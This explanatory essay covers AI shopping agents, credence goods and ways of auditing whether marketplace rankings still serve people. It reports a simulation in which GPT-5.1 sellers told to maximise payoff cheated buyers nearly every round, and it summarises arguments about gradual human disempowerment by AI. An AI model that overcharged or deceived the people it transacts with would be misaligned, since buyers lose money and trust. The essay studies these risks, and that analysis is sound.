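Economists distinguish products by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of *search goods*, which people can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of *experience goods*, which they can judge only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, which buyers may be unable to judge even after buying them. Car repairs are a standard example. A customer may still worry after paying the bill that the repair was unnecessary or never happened (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

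One product can have features of all three kinds. A parent buying children's headphones can see their colour in the shop and learn within a week whether they are comfortable. But if the headphones fail to protect the child's hearing, the damage may appear years later and could have other causes, so a false safety claim will get much the same reviews and return rate as a true one. Credence goods are the most exposed to gaming because even attentive buyers can't supply the missing information.

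Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind with GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the four sellers can tell which. Sellers can provide a cheap treatment, which costs them $2 and solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which costs them $6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60. In the version without rules, a seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

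A buyer who expects to be cheated in this way expects the treatment to work half the time. At a price of p dollars, she gets 5 − p dollars on average, so she should stay home if the price is above $3.40. The sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff tried to cheat nearly every time, and their higher price settled at around $4 to $6. Almost all the buyers bought anyway from the fourth of 16 rounds onward.

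When these buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, all four together earned $55 over the whole game, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying home. Their payoffs after each round gave them evidence that treatments were failing, but they kept buying once prices looked low enough. Reputation didn't have a consistent effect, though. With sellers that had no stated goal, buyers earned $184 when they could recognise sellers and $103 when they couldn't.

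Sellers rarely left big problems untreated when instructed to care about fairness or the total payoff. In single-round markets, requiring sellers to solve the problem also ended such under-treatment, and all the buyers took part. These results come from one model in an abstract game, and a commercial shopping agent would have different instructions. Still, they give little reason to assume that a buyer's agent will walk away from a bad seller.

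### When software writes for software

In a market with little human checking, an accidental preference can grow. A language model can write a listing, an agent can choose it, and later curators can count the sale as evidence of quality.

Suppose an agent compares two pairs of headphones and, because of the wording, chooses the worse pair 1.5 times as often as the better one. In each later round, the curator multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pairs' sales in the round before. The worse pair's share of sales goes from 60% to 69% to 77%, and reaches 88% in the fifth round. Now suppose a third of the worse pair's buyers return it, nobody returns the better pair, and the curator counts only sales without returns. The two pairs' counted sales are then equal, so the wording still gives the worse pair 60% of sales in each round, but its share no longer grows.

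Text written by AI systems can feed back into later models, just as sales data can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could then easily fall into the same behaviour. An AI system's praise for a pair of headphones could spread in the same way, even if nobody had tried them.

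Some evidence suggests that sellers' writing has already changed. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Ethayarajh and Frey (2026) measured how much the text of an Etsy listing helps a language model predict whether an AI agent would select it. This "machine-usable information" rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary of the research, the study covered over six million listings, and models from three companies gave nearly identical results. The same measure for human readers fell slightly, but not significantly.

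These data are observational, and many sellers may have had ChatGPT write their listings without thinking about shopping agents. The measure is also about how predictable an agent's choice is, not how good it is. The word "scarce", for example, made choices more predictable. The effect was almost absent in art and collectibles. Chicago Booth attributes this to sellers holding back because buyers there care about AI involvement. If that is right, human buyers still influence how sellers write.

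### Fewer reasons to publish

A shopping agent needs independent information, such as a laboratory's battery test, to check what producers claim, and somebody has to pay for that test. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen if people read only the machine's answer. Publishers would lose advertising and subscriptions, organisations like Wikimedia would struggle to attract donations, and writers wouldn't know whether anybody had read their work. They might publish worse material or stop, which would deprive the models of good sources.

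Suppose a magazine spends $20,000 testing headphones and earns 5 cents per visit. It needs 400,000 visits to break even. If nine in ten of those readers stop at an AI's answer, the magazine earns $2,000 and loses $18,000. A site that pays $5 for a machine-written article about the same headphones still makes money. The manufacturer doesn't need people to visit its page, because it profits when an AI agent reads the page and buys the headphones. So tests like the magazine's, which are the most useful information for checking a manufacturer's claims, could disappear first while the claims remain.

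Some publishers have found another source of income in deals with AI companies. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. Such deals are impractical for small publishers, and many cover the use of text in training but not in answers to individual questions. The overall argument is an extrapolation and doesn't include traffic figures. Pew's finding that people rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries is consistent with it, but doesn't show that anyone stopped publishing.

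### From a bad market to an economy that needs people less

Some writers think similar mechanisms could eventually affect much more than shopping. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning could cause a slow catastrophe, because machines will get much better at pursuing easily measured goals than at pursuing what people actually want. A shop, for example, can measure this week's sales more easily than whether its customers will be glad of their purchases in a year.

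People are more likely to notice that an optimiser has solved the wrong problem when they see its answer before acting on it and the mistakes are obvious. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a famous optimisation method, once used it to plan his diet on an early computer. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. A shopping agent's mistakes may be small, and the buyer may not see its choice until the product has shipped.

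Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people partly because people choose what to buy, and partly because production depends on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI replaces most workers, people may lose the wages that give them influence as customers. In *relative disempowerment*, they remain well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford basic necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy.

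A drifted market would lead to that outcome only if several things happened. People would have to stop checking what machines choose for them, and so far they mostly haven't. Agents still place very few orders, though their share is growing fast.

Markets may also lose human checks without gaining anything to replace them, but the evidence is mixed. The buyers in Erlei and Meub's study kept paying sellers that cheated them, whereas the assistants in the simulated rental market saved their users money even after sellers had adapted.

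Producers would also have to earn more by optimizing for machines in ways that leave people worse off. The Etsy study found no clear harm to human readers. Most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages, so a listing that confuses people would probably lose sales.

Even if all this happened, people would still have their incomes. An agent that buys the commuter bad headphones is spending her money, and other sellers still want her as a customer. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people lose serious influence mainly because they lose their work. That could happen in an economy with excellent rankings, and most people could keep their jobs through decades of terrible ones. The connection between drift and disempowerment is therefore weakest here. Bad rankings wouldn't be the main cause of disempowerment, but they would make it worse, since people would get less for whatever money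 they had left.

Governments and the public would also have to fail to respond. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and collective action. This seems a little unfair, because they do consider attempts to push back. For example, they argue that a state that redistributes AI profits would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes and might listen to them less. But they don't show that such side effects would outweigh the benefits, and Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

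### Why machine buyers might serve people better

People still pay and can switch to a better curator, but an experiment with human buyers suggests that this may depend on whether they can see the curator's goal. In Erlei (2025), *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human sellers could have a language model act for them and could choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose models were set to consider buyers' interests won most of the business, and the market did better than one with only humans. When the goals were hidden, the gains disappeared. A shopper can't easily tell what influenced her agent, and if she switches, the new agent may favor machine-written text as the old one did.

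In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse manipulation such as Facebook's click maximisation. If they had lost the power to do so, he expected them to eventually lose nearly all control, so he thought partial loss of control was unstable. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Both are informal judgements from 2019, and neither is much evidence of whether people will bother to correct a mediocre shopping agent.

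More capable models may also judge products better than a tired commuter does. In the mock shop, the newer Claude model made far fewer obvious mistakes about price than the older one. But good judgement can't make up for poor data, and an agent that relies on star ratings will still often choose the worse product.

The most promising reply is that agents can check things that people never would, as the rental assistants did with the small print. An agent could also save the claim that the battery lasts 40 hours, compare it with the battery's actual performance in spring and arrange a return. This would restore a correction that even careful shoppers often neglect, and it could give later curators better data than star ratings do. Such checking works less well for the children's headphones, because the agent can't observe the child's hearing any better than the parent can. The agent would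 need measurements from a laboratory, and the laboratory would need a way to earn money when most of its readers are software.

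## Measuring whether the curator's choices still serve people

A curator's own scores can't show whether its choices have become worse, because producers try to raise those scores. To find out, a shop, a regulator or a consumer group has to compare the scores with information that producers didn't write. It can get this information from blind ratings, what happens after purchases, randomly placed listings, the choices of well-informed people and, less reliably, other curators.

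### Blind ratings of a random sample

The simplest check is to draw listings at random, ask people how well each product would serve them, and compare their answers with the curator's scores. The raters shouldn't see the scores, ranks or badges, because these could influence their answers.

Having people judge listings is cheap. For the Etsy study *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Ethayarajh and Frey paid people $4 to judge 20 listings, or 20 cents each. At that rate, five opinions on each of 300 pairs of headphones would cost $300. But these raters see only the listing, so they can't tell a false claim of 40 hours' battery life from a true one. Checking the claims requires buying the headphones, which at $129 a pair would cost $38,700 before any testing.

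A random sample also contains few of the listings that shoppers choose. In the earlier power-law example with the larger discrepancy, the score worked well across the whole market but poorly among the top one in 1,000 listings. A random sample of 300 listings has about a 26% chance of including any of those. A tester should therefore draw some listings from the whole catalogue and others from the top of the ranking.

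Language models can rate listings for much less money, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these models have their own biases. The models could give high ratings to the edits that the check should catch. The ρ from CHASE isn't a substitute either, because it doesn't compare quality with rank.

### What happens after the purchase

Shops already record returns, complaints and repeat purchases, so these cost almost nothing to collect. They reflect the product itself, but they arrive late and depend on the shop's rules. If a shop starts charging $8 for returns, fewer people will send their headphones back, even though the headphones fit no better. Buyers don't complain about harm they can't detect, such as damage to a child's hearing. And if an agent reorders automatically, a repeat purchase may not mean the person was satisfied.

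Comparing a listing's claims with the product that arrives can reveal problems that buyers miss. *GroundedGEO* (2026) describes a cheaper version that uses documents instead of products. For each of 50 shopping queries, a program compares the claims in a listing with a packet of evidence. It lowers the listing's rank for relevant claims that the evidence doesn't support. In one case, independent sources contradicted a product's claim to have a GREENGUARD Gold certificate. The program doesn't penalize claims that the evidence can't settle. A headphone maker could therefore avoid a penalty by replacing "40 hours" with a vaguer claim, such as "power for your longest days".

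Even prices can be hard to check. Bogdan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full price from the published terms at only 18. At the others, a checker may have to go through the checkout to find the price. Only 115 merchants supplied enough evidence to be ranked. They scored well, with a median of 89 to 90, but that median doesn't cover the 215 that couldn't be ranked.

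### A few random places

Sales and returns data cover only products that people saw and bought. Headphones ranked 400th may be excellent, but they get no reviews if nobody finds them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) explains that users give feedback only on what a recommender shows them, and that training on this feedback reinforces the earlier choices. A curator can learn about products people haven't seen by reserving a few prominent places for random listings.

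Suppose a shop does this in 1% of searches. Three months after each purchase, it asks whether the buyer would choose the same headphones again. The table gives invented figures for the first year and for two ways things could get worse.

| Would choose the same pair again | First year | If quality falls | If rank stops indicating quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the top-ranked pair | 80% | 70% | 60% |
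| Buyers of a randomly placed pair | 60% | 50% | 60% |

A shop with only the first row would see a decline in both cases, but wouldn't know whether it needed better headphones or a better ranking. The difference between the rows measures the quality signal. It stays at 20 points when quality falls and disappears when rank becomes uninformative.

Collecting this information means that shoppers sometimes see worse products. In the ten-pair example at the start, the top pair served people 35 points better than a random one, so random selection in 1% of purchases would lower the score by 0.35 points per shopper on average. *Online Matching* (2023) warns that showing too many poor videos can seriously harm users' experience. Its experiments on a large video platform used separate slices of the catalogue, each with 6% of user traffic. If only the users had been divided, both groups would have shared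 the same videos, including any that the experiment had helped people discover.

*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) criticises giving every item equal exposure because some of the views go to popular items that people would find anyway, and others go to poor items that will never succeed. This is a good objection if the platform wants to discover promising items. But to measure how much better its ranking is than chance, the platform needs data on the poor items too.

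Shoppers still choose what to buy when a platform places listings at random. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (2017) notes that ratings are unbiased if items are assigned independently of users' private preferences, but a platform can't force somebody to stay at a particular hotel. Shoppers who buy the randomly placed headphones probably like them more than most people would, which makes the random listings look too good. A shopping agent could assign products itself, but few users would agree to this unless the candidates were nearly tied.

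### Informed people and other curators

A consumer group could let 20 commuters wear the same eight pairs of headphones on the train, show them the laboratory results and ask each to choose one pair. It could then give an agent the eight listings and ask it to choose one. This takes weeks, and the group has to buy the headphones. The panel's preferences may also differ from those of the person the agent serves. If two informed commuters choose the same pair only 40% of the time, an agent that agrees with them 40% of the time does as well as another commuter would.

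*CAVEAT* (2026) specifies the user's requirements in advance and scores agents' purchases in a mock shop against them, so it needs no panel. When the shop listed the platform's preferred products first, with no other manipulation, the share of optimal purchases fell to 75.0%, even though the agents could re-sort and filter the results. Such a test covers only the requirements somebody thought to write down, which may not include the commuter's glasses.

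Asking several assistants the same question is a much easier check. If three assistants recommend three different products, at most one has recommended the best, unless there is a tie. Agreement is weaker evidence that a recommendation is good, because language models share biases, such as a preference for machine-written text.

### Machine-usable information on Etsy

These checks can show that a curator serves people badly, but they don't show whether producers have adapted to machines. Ethayarajh and Frey try to detect this adaptation in their study of Etsy. They define a *mecha-nudge* as a change in presentation, whether or not the seller intends it, that systematically influences AI agents without making people's decisions materially harder.

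The formal definition of machine-usable information is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

X is the text, and Y is the decision to select the listing or pass. If the model gave the actual decision a probability of p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. H(Y) is the model's average surprise when it predicts decisions without the text, and H(Y | X) is its average surprise when it has the text. Only information the model can use counts. Encrypting a listing preserves its contents, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use them to predict the decision.

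Suppose an agent selects half of all listings, and a model predicts each decision. Without the listing's text, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a surprise of 1 bit. If the model reads the text and gives the actual decision a probability of 80%, the surprise falls to 0.32 bits, so the text supplied 0.68 bits. If the model gives the actual decision only 30%, the surprise rises to 1.74 bits, so the text supplied −0.74 bits and made the prediction worse.

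Ethayarajh and Frey had 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 5.0 million from afterwards. They drew large samples from both periods and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini read each title and description and decided whether to select the item. Its instructions were to select only exceptional ones.
2. The researchers discarded listings until there were equal numbers of selections and rejections.
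3. For each period, they trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the decisions from the text, and another to predict them without it.
4. They compared the two copies' predictions on listings that neither had seen in training.

The main result therefore comes from 19,898 test listings, not six million. Machine-usable information rose by 0.143 bits, from 0.645 to 0.788 out of a possible 1. This is roughly equivalent to the model giving the actual decision a probability of 86%, up from 78%.

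The researchers repeated the comparison in several ways to test other explanations.

| Version of the comparison | Change in bits |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.143 |
| Allowing for price, reviews, rating and discounts | 0.117 |
| GPT-5-mini also sees the price | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 makes the decisions | 0.117 |
| Qwen3 makes the decisions | 0.122 |
| Older listings before and after a rewrite by GPT-5-mini | 0.019 |
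| Official drug labels from before and after ChatGPT | 0.003 |

The drug labels follow regulated templates, so their writers had little freedom to adapt. The labels didn't change, which is evidence against a general trend or a flaw in the method as the cause of the rise. AI-assisted writing doesn't seem to explain the rise either. Rewriting older listings with AI added very little machine-usable information, and a detector classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written.

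Machine-usable information was 0.110 bits higher in the first half of 2023 than in the months just before ChatGPT's release. The difference shrank to 0.054 a year later and grew to 0.120 in the first half of 2025. The last increase fits the release of ChatGPT Search in October 2024, which could read live listings. The first is harder to explain, because ChatGPT couldn't read live listings in early 2023 and sellers had little to gain from adapting to it. Chicago Booth mentions the possibility that sellers treated language models as stand-ins for human buyers. They may have asked ChatGPT to evaluate a listing and changed the text accordingly.

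Part of the initial jump could also come from the data. The older and newer listings came in separate extracts, and the jump falls exactly where they meet. No older listing in the sample had more than 56 reviews, while newer ones had as many as 14,068, even though the older ones had more time to collect them. So the extracts may differ in more than age. Such a difference wouldn't explain the later fall and rise, which occurred entirely within the newer extract.

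The effect also varied by product. With Gemma 3 making the decisions, the rise was 0.29 bits for clothing and 0.25 for electronics. Four of the 15 categories showed no significant change: art and collectibles, books and other media, weddings, and bath and beauty. The estimate for art is fairly precise, at 0.014 bits across 16,718 listings. The estimate for bath and beauty is less precise because it comes from only 669 listings, and at 0.116 bits it is about the same as the significant rise for home goods.

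The study detects optimisation for machines but does not measure whether it harms buyers. Machine-usable information would rise if sellers tailored their listings to the model. It would also rise if sellers of poor items honestly described them as junk, because rejections would be easier to predict, and that change would benefit buyers. The study had no data on sales or returns. Among the listings the model would select, those with more machine-usable information had more reviews after ChatGPT's release. This suggests they sold better, but it does not show whether their buyers were happier.

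A separate study tested whether people's choices had also become easier to predict. Each of 689 participants saw ten older and ten newer listings, said whether they liked each product, and estimated how well someone with the listing could predict that answer. Among the 525 who gave consistent answers, human-usable information was 0.015 bits lower for the newer listings (95% interval for the change, −0.044 to 0.014), so the listings probably didn't become more informative for everyone. This measure doesn't capture regret, which people can feel even about choices they predicted well.

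### Why accuracy is not welfare

Tests of shopping agents often count how often the agent chooses the best product. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) uses an example with three options, worth 100, 99 and 0 to the buyer, to show how this can mislead. An agent that chooses the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets the buyer 90 on average. Another agent makes twice as many mistakes, but always takes the option worth 99 when it misses the best one, so it gets the buyer 99.8 on average.

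Sellers' reactions can also make a more accurate agent worse for the buyer. Ning simulated two sellers of subscriptions with setup charges, usage fees and conditional credits. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three equivalent descriptions of its charges. One is plain, another reorders the clauses, and the third requires the reader to convert units. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads both contracts and chooses a seller or buys nothing.

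In one version, the model turns the contracts into formulas, and a program calculates the totals and chooses the better offer. In another, the model receives verified totals and makes the choice itself. The *surplus* is what the service is worth to the buyer, minus the payment and a small charge for computing.

| | Formulas and calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice, with all seller strategies equally common | 84.00% | 68.57% |
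| Buyer's surplus, with all seller strategies equally common | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| Buyer's surplus when sellers choose strategies for profit | 32.92 | 53.06 |

The last row gives the buyer's worst outcome among those in which neither seller could profit by changing its strategy. The reversal comes from the sellers, who charge a markup of 4 when the buyer uses the calculator and no markup when the buyer has verified totals. Rare but costly mistakes, which caused the reversal in the example with three options, don't explain this one, because the calculator is better in the first two rows.

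The calculator's mistakes are less common, but they make high prices profitable. Suppose two sellers both charge a markup of 4 and use reordered clauses. If the buyer has a calculator and one seller cuts its markup to 0, that seller's profit falls from 28.23 to 20.40. With verified totals and a plain description, the same cut raises its profit from 31.87 to 34.20.

In one scenario, the buyer was offered two services worth 288 and 348, with true total costs of 166.8 and 288. The model left some charges out of its formulas, so the calculator returned totals of 129 and 162 and selected the second offer. The arithmetic was right, but the buyer got a surplus of 60 instead of the 121.2 available from the first offer.

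The reversal is better evidence of what can happen than of what is likely. Ning used one small model and invented contracts, and the sellers couldn't set a markup below zero. When Ning tested the same seller strategies on new scenarios, verified totals still gave the buyer 25.5 more, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 42.1. But when Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' best strategies, the advantage ranged from −13 to 34. The simulation also supplied the totals automatically, whereas Bogdan and colleagues found that few merchants publish enough information to calculate them.

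A tester should record how much each wrong choice costs the buyer, and repeat the test after sellers have had time to change their prices and listings.

### Groups that an average hides

An average can hide losses to a minority. Suppose a shop changes its ranking and headphone sales rise by 3%, both among people who wear glasses and among those who don't. A later survey finds that satisfaction rose by 2 points among the 90% of buyers who don't wear glasses and fell by 12 points among the 10% who do. Average satisfaction rose by 0.6 points, so the increase in sales was a correct signal overall, but it was misleading for buyers who wear glasses, because their satisfaction fell.

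*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a way to look for such failures in past A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. The method compares an early proxy, such as visits to a site, with a later outcome, such as purchases. Amudala applied it to 80 simulated tests built from public data on advertising and short videos.

| | Advertising | Short videos |
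|---|---|---|
| Number of simulated tests | 50 | 30 |
| Proxy agreed with the later outcome overall | 100% | 97% |
| Proxy within a group contradicted the overall later outcome | 13% | 68% |

The later outcome improved in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests, so a company could have matched the proxies' excellent results in the second row by approving every change.

The last row shows how much an overall result can hide, but it probably exaggerates the proxy's failures. Amudala compares each group's proxy with the later outcome for all users, not for that group. If heavy viewers watched less both at first and later, the proxy predicted their behavior correctly but still counts as wrong. Some contradictions will also occur by chance, and Amudala does not correct for this.

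Amudala suggests tolerating a rate of up to 70% if the proxy is right overall. That seems far too lenient if the contradictions reflect real losses. A shop would do better to compare each group's proxy with the same group's later outcome, as in the headphone example. This works only for groups the shop can identify, and most shops don't know, for example, which customers wear glasses.

### Matching warning signs to outcomes

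A rise in returns could mean that the headphones have become worse or that the curator has started choosing the wrong ones. The table combines signs to tell such cases apart once the shop has ruled out other causes, such as a change in who shops there.

| Warning sign | Outcome it indicates |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction falls equally among buyers of top-ranked and randomly placed listings | Worse items |
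| Randomly bought products do worse in the same laboratory tests | Worse items |
| Top-ranked listings satisfy buyers no better than randomly placed ones | An uninformative rank |
| Informed people reject the curator's choices more often, although the products haven't changed | An uninformative rank |
| Top-ranked listings are better for most people but not for one group | An uninformative rank for that group |
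| Sellers spend more on rewriting, but satisfaction and the order of products stay the same | Wasted effort |

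## Telling drift from other causes of decline

Suppose an auditor finds that the correlation between a marketplace's scores and independent quality ratings has fallen from 0.45 to 0.30 in a year. The ranking seems to have become less informative, but this is drift only if producers' adaptation caused the fall. Machine-learning researchers use "drift" more broadly, for any change in the process that generates a model's data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from "performative" changes, which result from using the model and include the market drift described here.

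### Five other explanations

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A changed ranker | The shop gives more weight to fast delivery | Score the same listings with the old and new rankers |
| New kinds of producer | Hundreds of new makers join | Look only at producers present in both years |
| Changed tastes | Commuters now want to hear traffic | Ask today's buyers to rate last year's products too |
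| Paid placement | The shop sells the top three places | Leave out the paid places |
| A different sample | The auditor rated the whole catalogue last year and the first page this year | Draw both samples in the same way |

Curators often change how they rank items. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2024), Etsy began that year to give more weight to detailed descriptions, good photographs and sellers' service records. In a 30-day experiment, four- and five-star reviews rose and refund requests fell. An auditor who didn't know about the change might have credited the sellers with the improvement.

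Even careful researchers can miss changes a platform makes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticise a study of Facebook's feed published in *Science*. The study didn't account for temporary emergency measures that Facebook took after the 2020 US election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Its readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm limits misinformation.

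New producers can weaken a ranking even if nobody already in the market changes anything. Suppose quality and discrepancy have equal variances among established headphone makers, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Newcomers then make up half the catalogue. Their headphones are two standard deviations worse on average but score just as high because their customers rate generously. The correlation is still 0.71 within each group, but it falls to 0.50 across the catalogue. If the newcomers came because high scores were easy to get, their arrival is arguably a form of adaptation too.

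Looking at something the suspected cause shouldn't affect helps rule out changed tastes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) argues that Facebook's algorithm caused a fall in reactions to news. The researchers checked whether publishers had posted less and whether reactions to other posts had also changed.

### How a sample can create a decline

The way an auditor picks listings can produce a large apparent fall on its own. Take the equal-variance model again, with M = G + ξ and a correlation of 0.71, and look only at the top tenth of listings by score. Their scores are close together, with a variance of 0.34 instead of 2. Quality equals M/2 plus a remainder with a variance of 0.5, and selecting by score doesn't affect the remainder. Within the top tenth, the covariance of quality and score is therefore 0.34/2 = 0.17, and the variance of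 quality is 0.34/4 + 0.5 = 0.585. The correlation is

0.17 / √(0.585 × 0.34) ≈ 0.38.

| Listings in the sample | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.52 |
| Top tenth | 0.38 |
| Top hundredth | 0.30 |

The decline in this table happens without any gaming. An auditor who rated the first 50 results every year would also see a decline if the catalogue grew from 500 listings to 5,000, because the first 50 would go from the top tenth to the top hundredth. Auditors therefore have to sample the whole pool, including listings that hardly anyone sees. If they add more listings from the top, they should analyse these separately or give them less weight in the overall figure.

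Spending less on ratings can have a similar effect. Suppose two people's ratings of the same product have a correlation of only 0.3, and the true correlation between score and quality is 0.545. An auditor who averages five ratings per listing will measure a correlation of about 0.45 between score and quality, while one who uses a single rating will measure about 0.30. Cutting the number of ratings from five to one could therefore account for the whole decline in the opening example.

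### Comparisons that isolate adaptation

An auditor who has saved last year's listings can score them with today's curator. If last year's curator is still available, the auditor can score both years' listings with both curators, which gives four combinations. These correlations with quality are invented.

| | Last year's curator | Today's curator |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's listings | 0.45 | 0.44 |
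| Today's listings | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Today's curator still works on the old listings, so the decline comes from the listings. If a change of curator were responsible, both figures in the right-hand column would be low. Repeating the comparison with only the producers present in both years would rule out a change in who is selling. This method doesn't work for scores based on clicks or sales, which a saved page can't reproduce. Companies also retire old models, as Google did with a version of Gemini during the mock-shop experiments.

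Comparing edited listings with unedited ones gives better evidence of the cause, but producers choose when to edit. A producer with falling sales has more reason to rewrite its page, so edited listings might have differed from the rest even without the edits. The comparison is more convincing if ease of editing depends on something other than the producer's situation.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes a similar case on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a cover letter. In April 2023 the site launched a tool that writes a letter from the job description with one click. The site gave no advance notice and offered the tool only to members on its more expensive plans. Before the launch, members who would get access and those who would not wrote letters that were about equally tailored to the job, as measured by shared keywords. Access to the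 tool then raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations.

The link between how tailored a letter was and the chance that an employer would contact its writer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it, so employers seem to have become more sceptical of tailored letters in general. Cui and colleagues found that the benefit of tailoring had fallen at every level, so the decline can't be fully explained by employers wanting only a minimum of tailoring that more letters now reached.

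The evidence is weaker for the 52% fall than for the effect on letters. The 52% comes from comparing the whole market before and after, because members with and without the tool competed for the same jobs, which left no part of the market unaffected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, which could account for some of the fall. The study also measures how much employers relied on tailoring, not whether the tailored letters came from better workers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, fit a model to data from the same site and estimate that if letters carried no information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

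A change in the curator's rule can serve as a natural experiment, because the rule takes effect at once and producers need time to respond. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) studies eBay's badge for top-rated sellers. Until February 2016, the criteria included bad feedback and low ratings from buyers. The new criteria covered mainly things that sellers control, such as cancelling orders and shipping late. The new rule itself immediately changed which sellers qualified. Over the next six months, sellers improved on the measures that now counted, and those just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it.

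A change in buyers' tastes wouldn't produce a difference at the threshold, but luck might. Some sellers were probably just below it because of a few bad months and would have recovered anyway. An auditor can check for this by making the same comparison for a year before the threshold existed. eBay also announced the change five months in advance, so some sellers may have adapted before it took effect. Faster shipping is good for buyers, so the difference is evidence of adaptation but not of drift.

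Hui and colleagues also compared product categories. The new rule made the badge easier to get in categories where buyers had been harsh critics, and sellers there improved less. To look for drift, an auditor could compare categories where machines influence many sales with categories where they influence few. On Etsy, art is a plausible comparison group for electronics, because machine-usable information rose considerably for electronics but hardly rose for art. If the correlation between score and quality fell from 0.45 to 0.30 in electronics and from 0.44 to 0.41 in art, the extra fall of 0.12 in electronics would be a rough estimate of the effect of exposure to machines. This assumes that the two correlations would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

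A curator can also run its own experiment. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors don't show whether a model caused the change they detect. Their test divides cases into groups, assigns each group an arbitrary prediction and swaps the predictions after a fixed period. If the mix of new cases repeatedly shifts with the predictions, the predictions are influencing it. A marketplace could similarly reward long descriptions in half its categories and short ones in the other half, and swap the rules every three months. If descriptions get longer and shorter with the rule, sellers are adapting to it.

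The test worked better with longer periods, which give adaptation more time to build up. In simulations without adaptation, it still reported adaptation in 0% to 20% of runs, although Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance level at 1%. A marketplace would therefore want to repeat the experiment before blaming its sellers for a decline.

### Ranking producers by their tendency to game

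An auditor may also want to know which producers to inspect first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this problem with American health insurers, which receive more public money for patients with more diagnoses. Some report diagnoses that patients don't have. Let d* be the true share of an insurer's patients with a certain illness and d the share it reports. The insurer chooses d to maximise

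R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ (lambda) is the insurer's reluctance to game. If R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, the best choice is d = d* + 1/(2λ).

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 12% |
| Reluctance to game (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| Reported share | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ consistent with the report | 5 | 3.7 |

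An auditor sees only the reported shares. Insurer 1's 10% could mean a true share of 5% and a λ of 10, or a true share of 8% and a λ of 25. The insurer could also be reporting honestly. The data therefore give only a lower limit for λ, reached if every reported diagnosis is false. The auditor would need to know the true share to find the exact value. Ranking insurers by the lower limit would put the wrong one first here, because Insurer 2 has sicker patients.

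Chang and colleagues prove that the auditor can still find the correct order under certain assumptions. They treat each insurer like a medical treatment and estimate what a different insurer would report for the same patients. Insurer 2 would report 5% + 1.7% = 6.7% for Insurer 1's patients, while Insurer 1 reports 10%, so Insurer 1 is more inclined to game. The auditor estimates this by comparing similar patients at the two insurers, which reveals the 3.3-point difference but not how much either insurer exaggerates.

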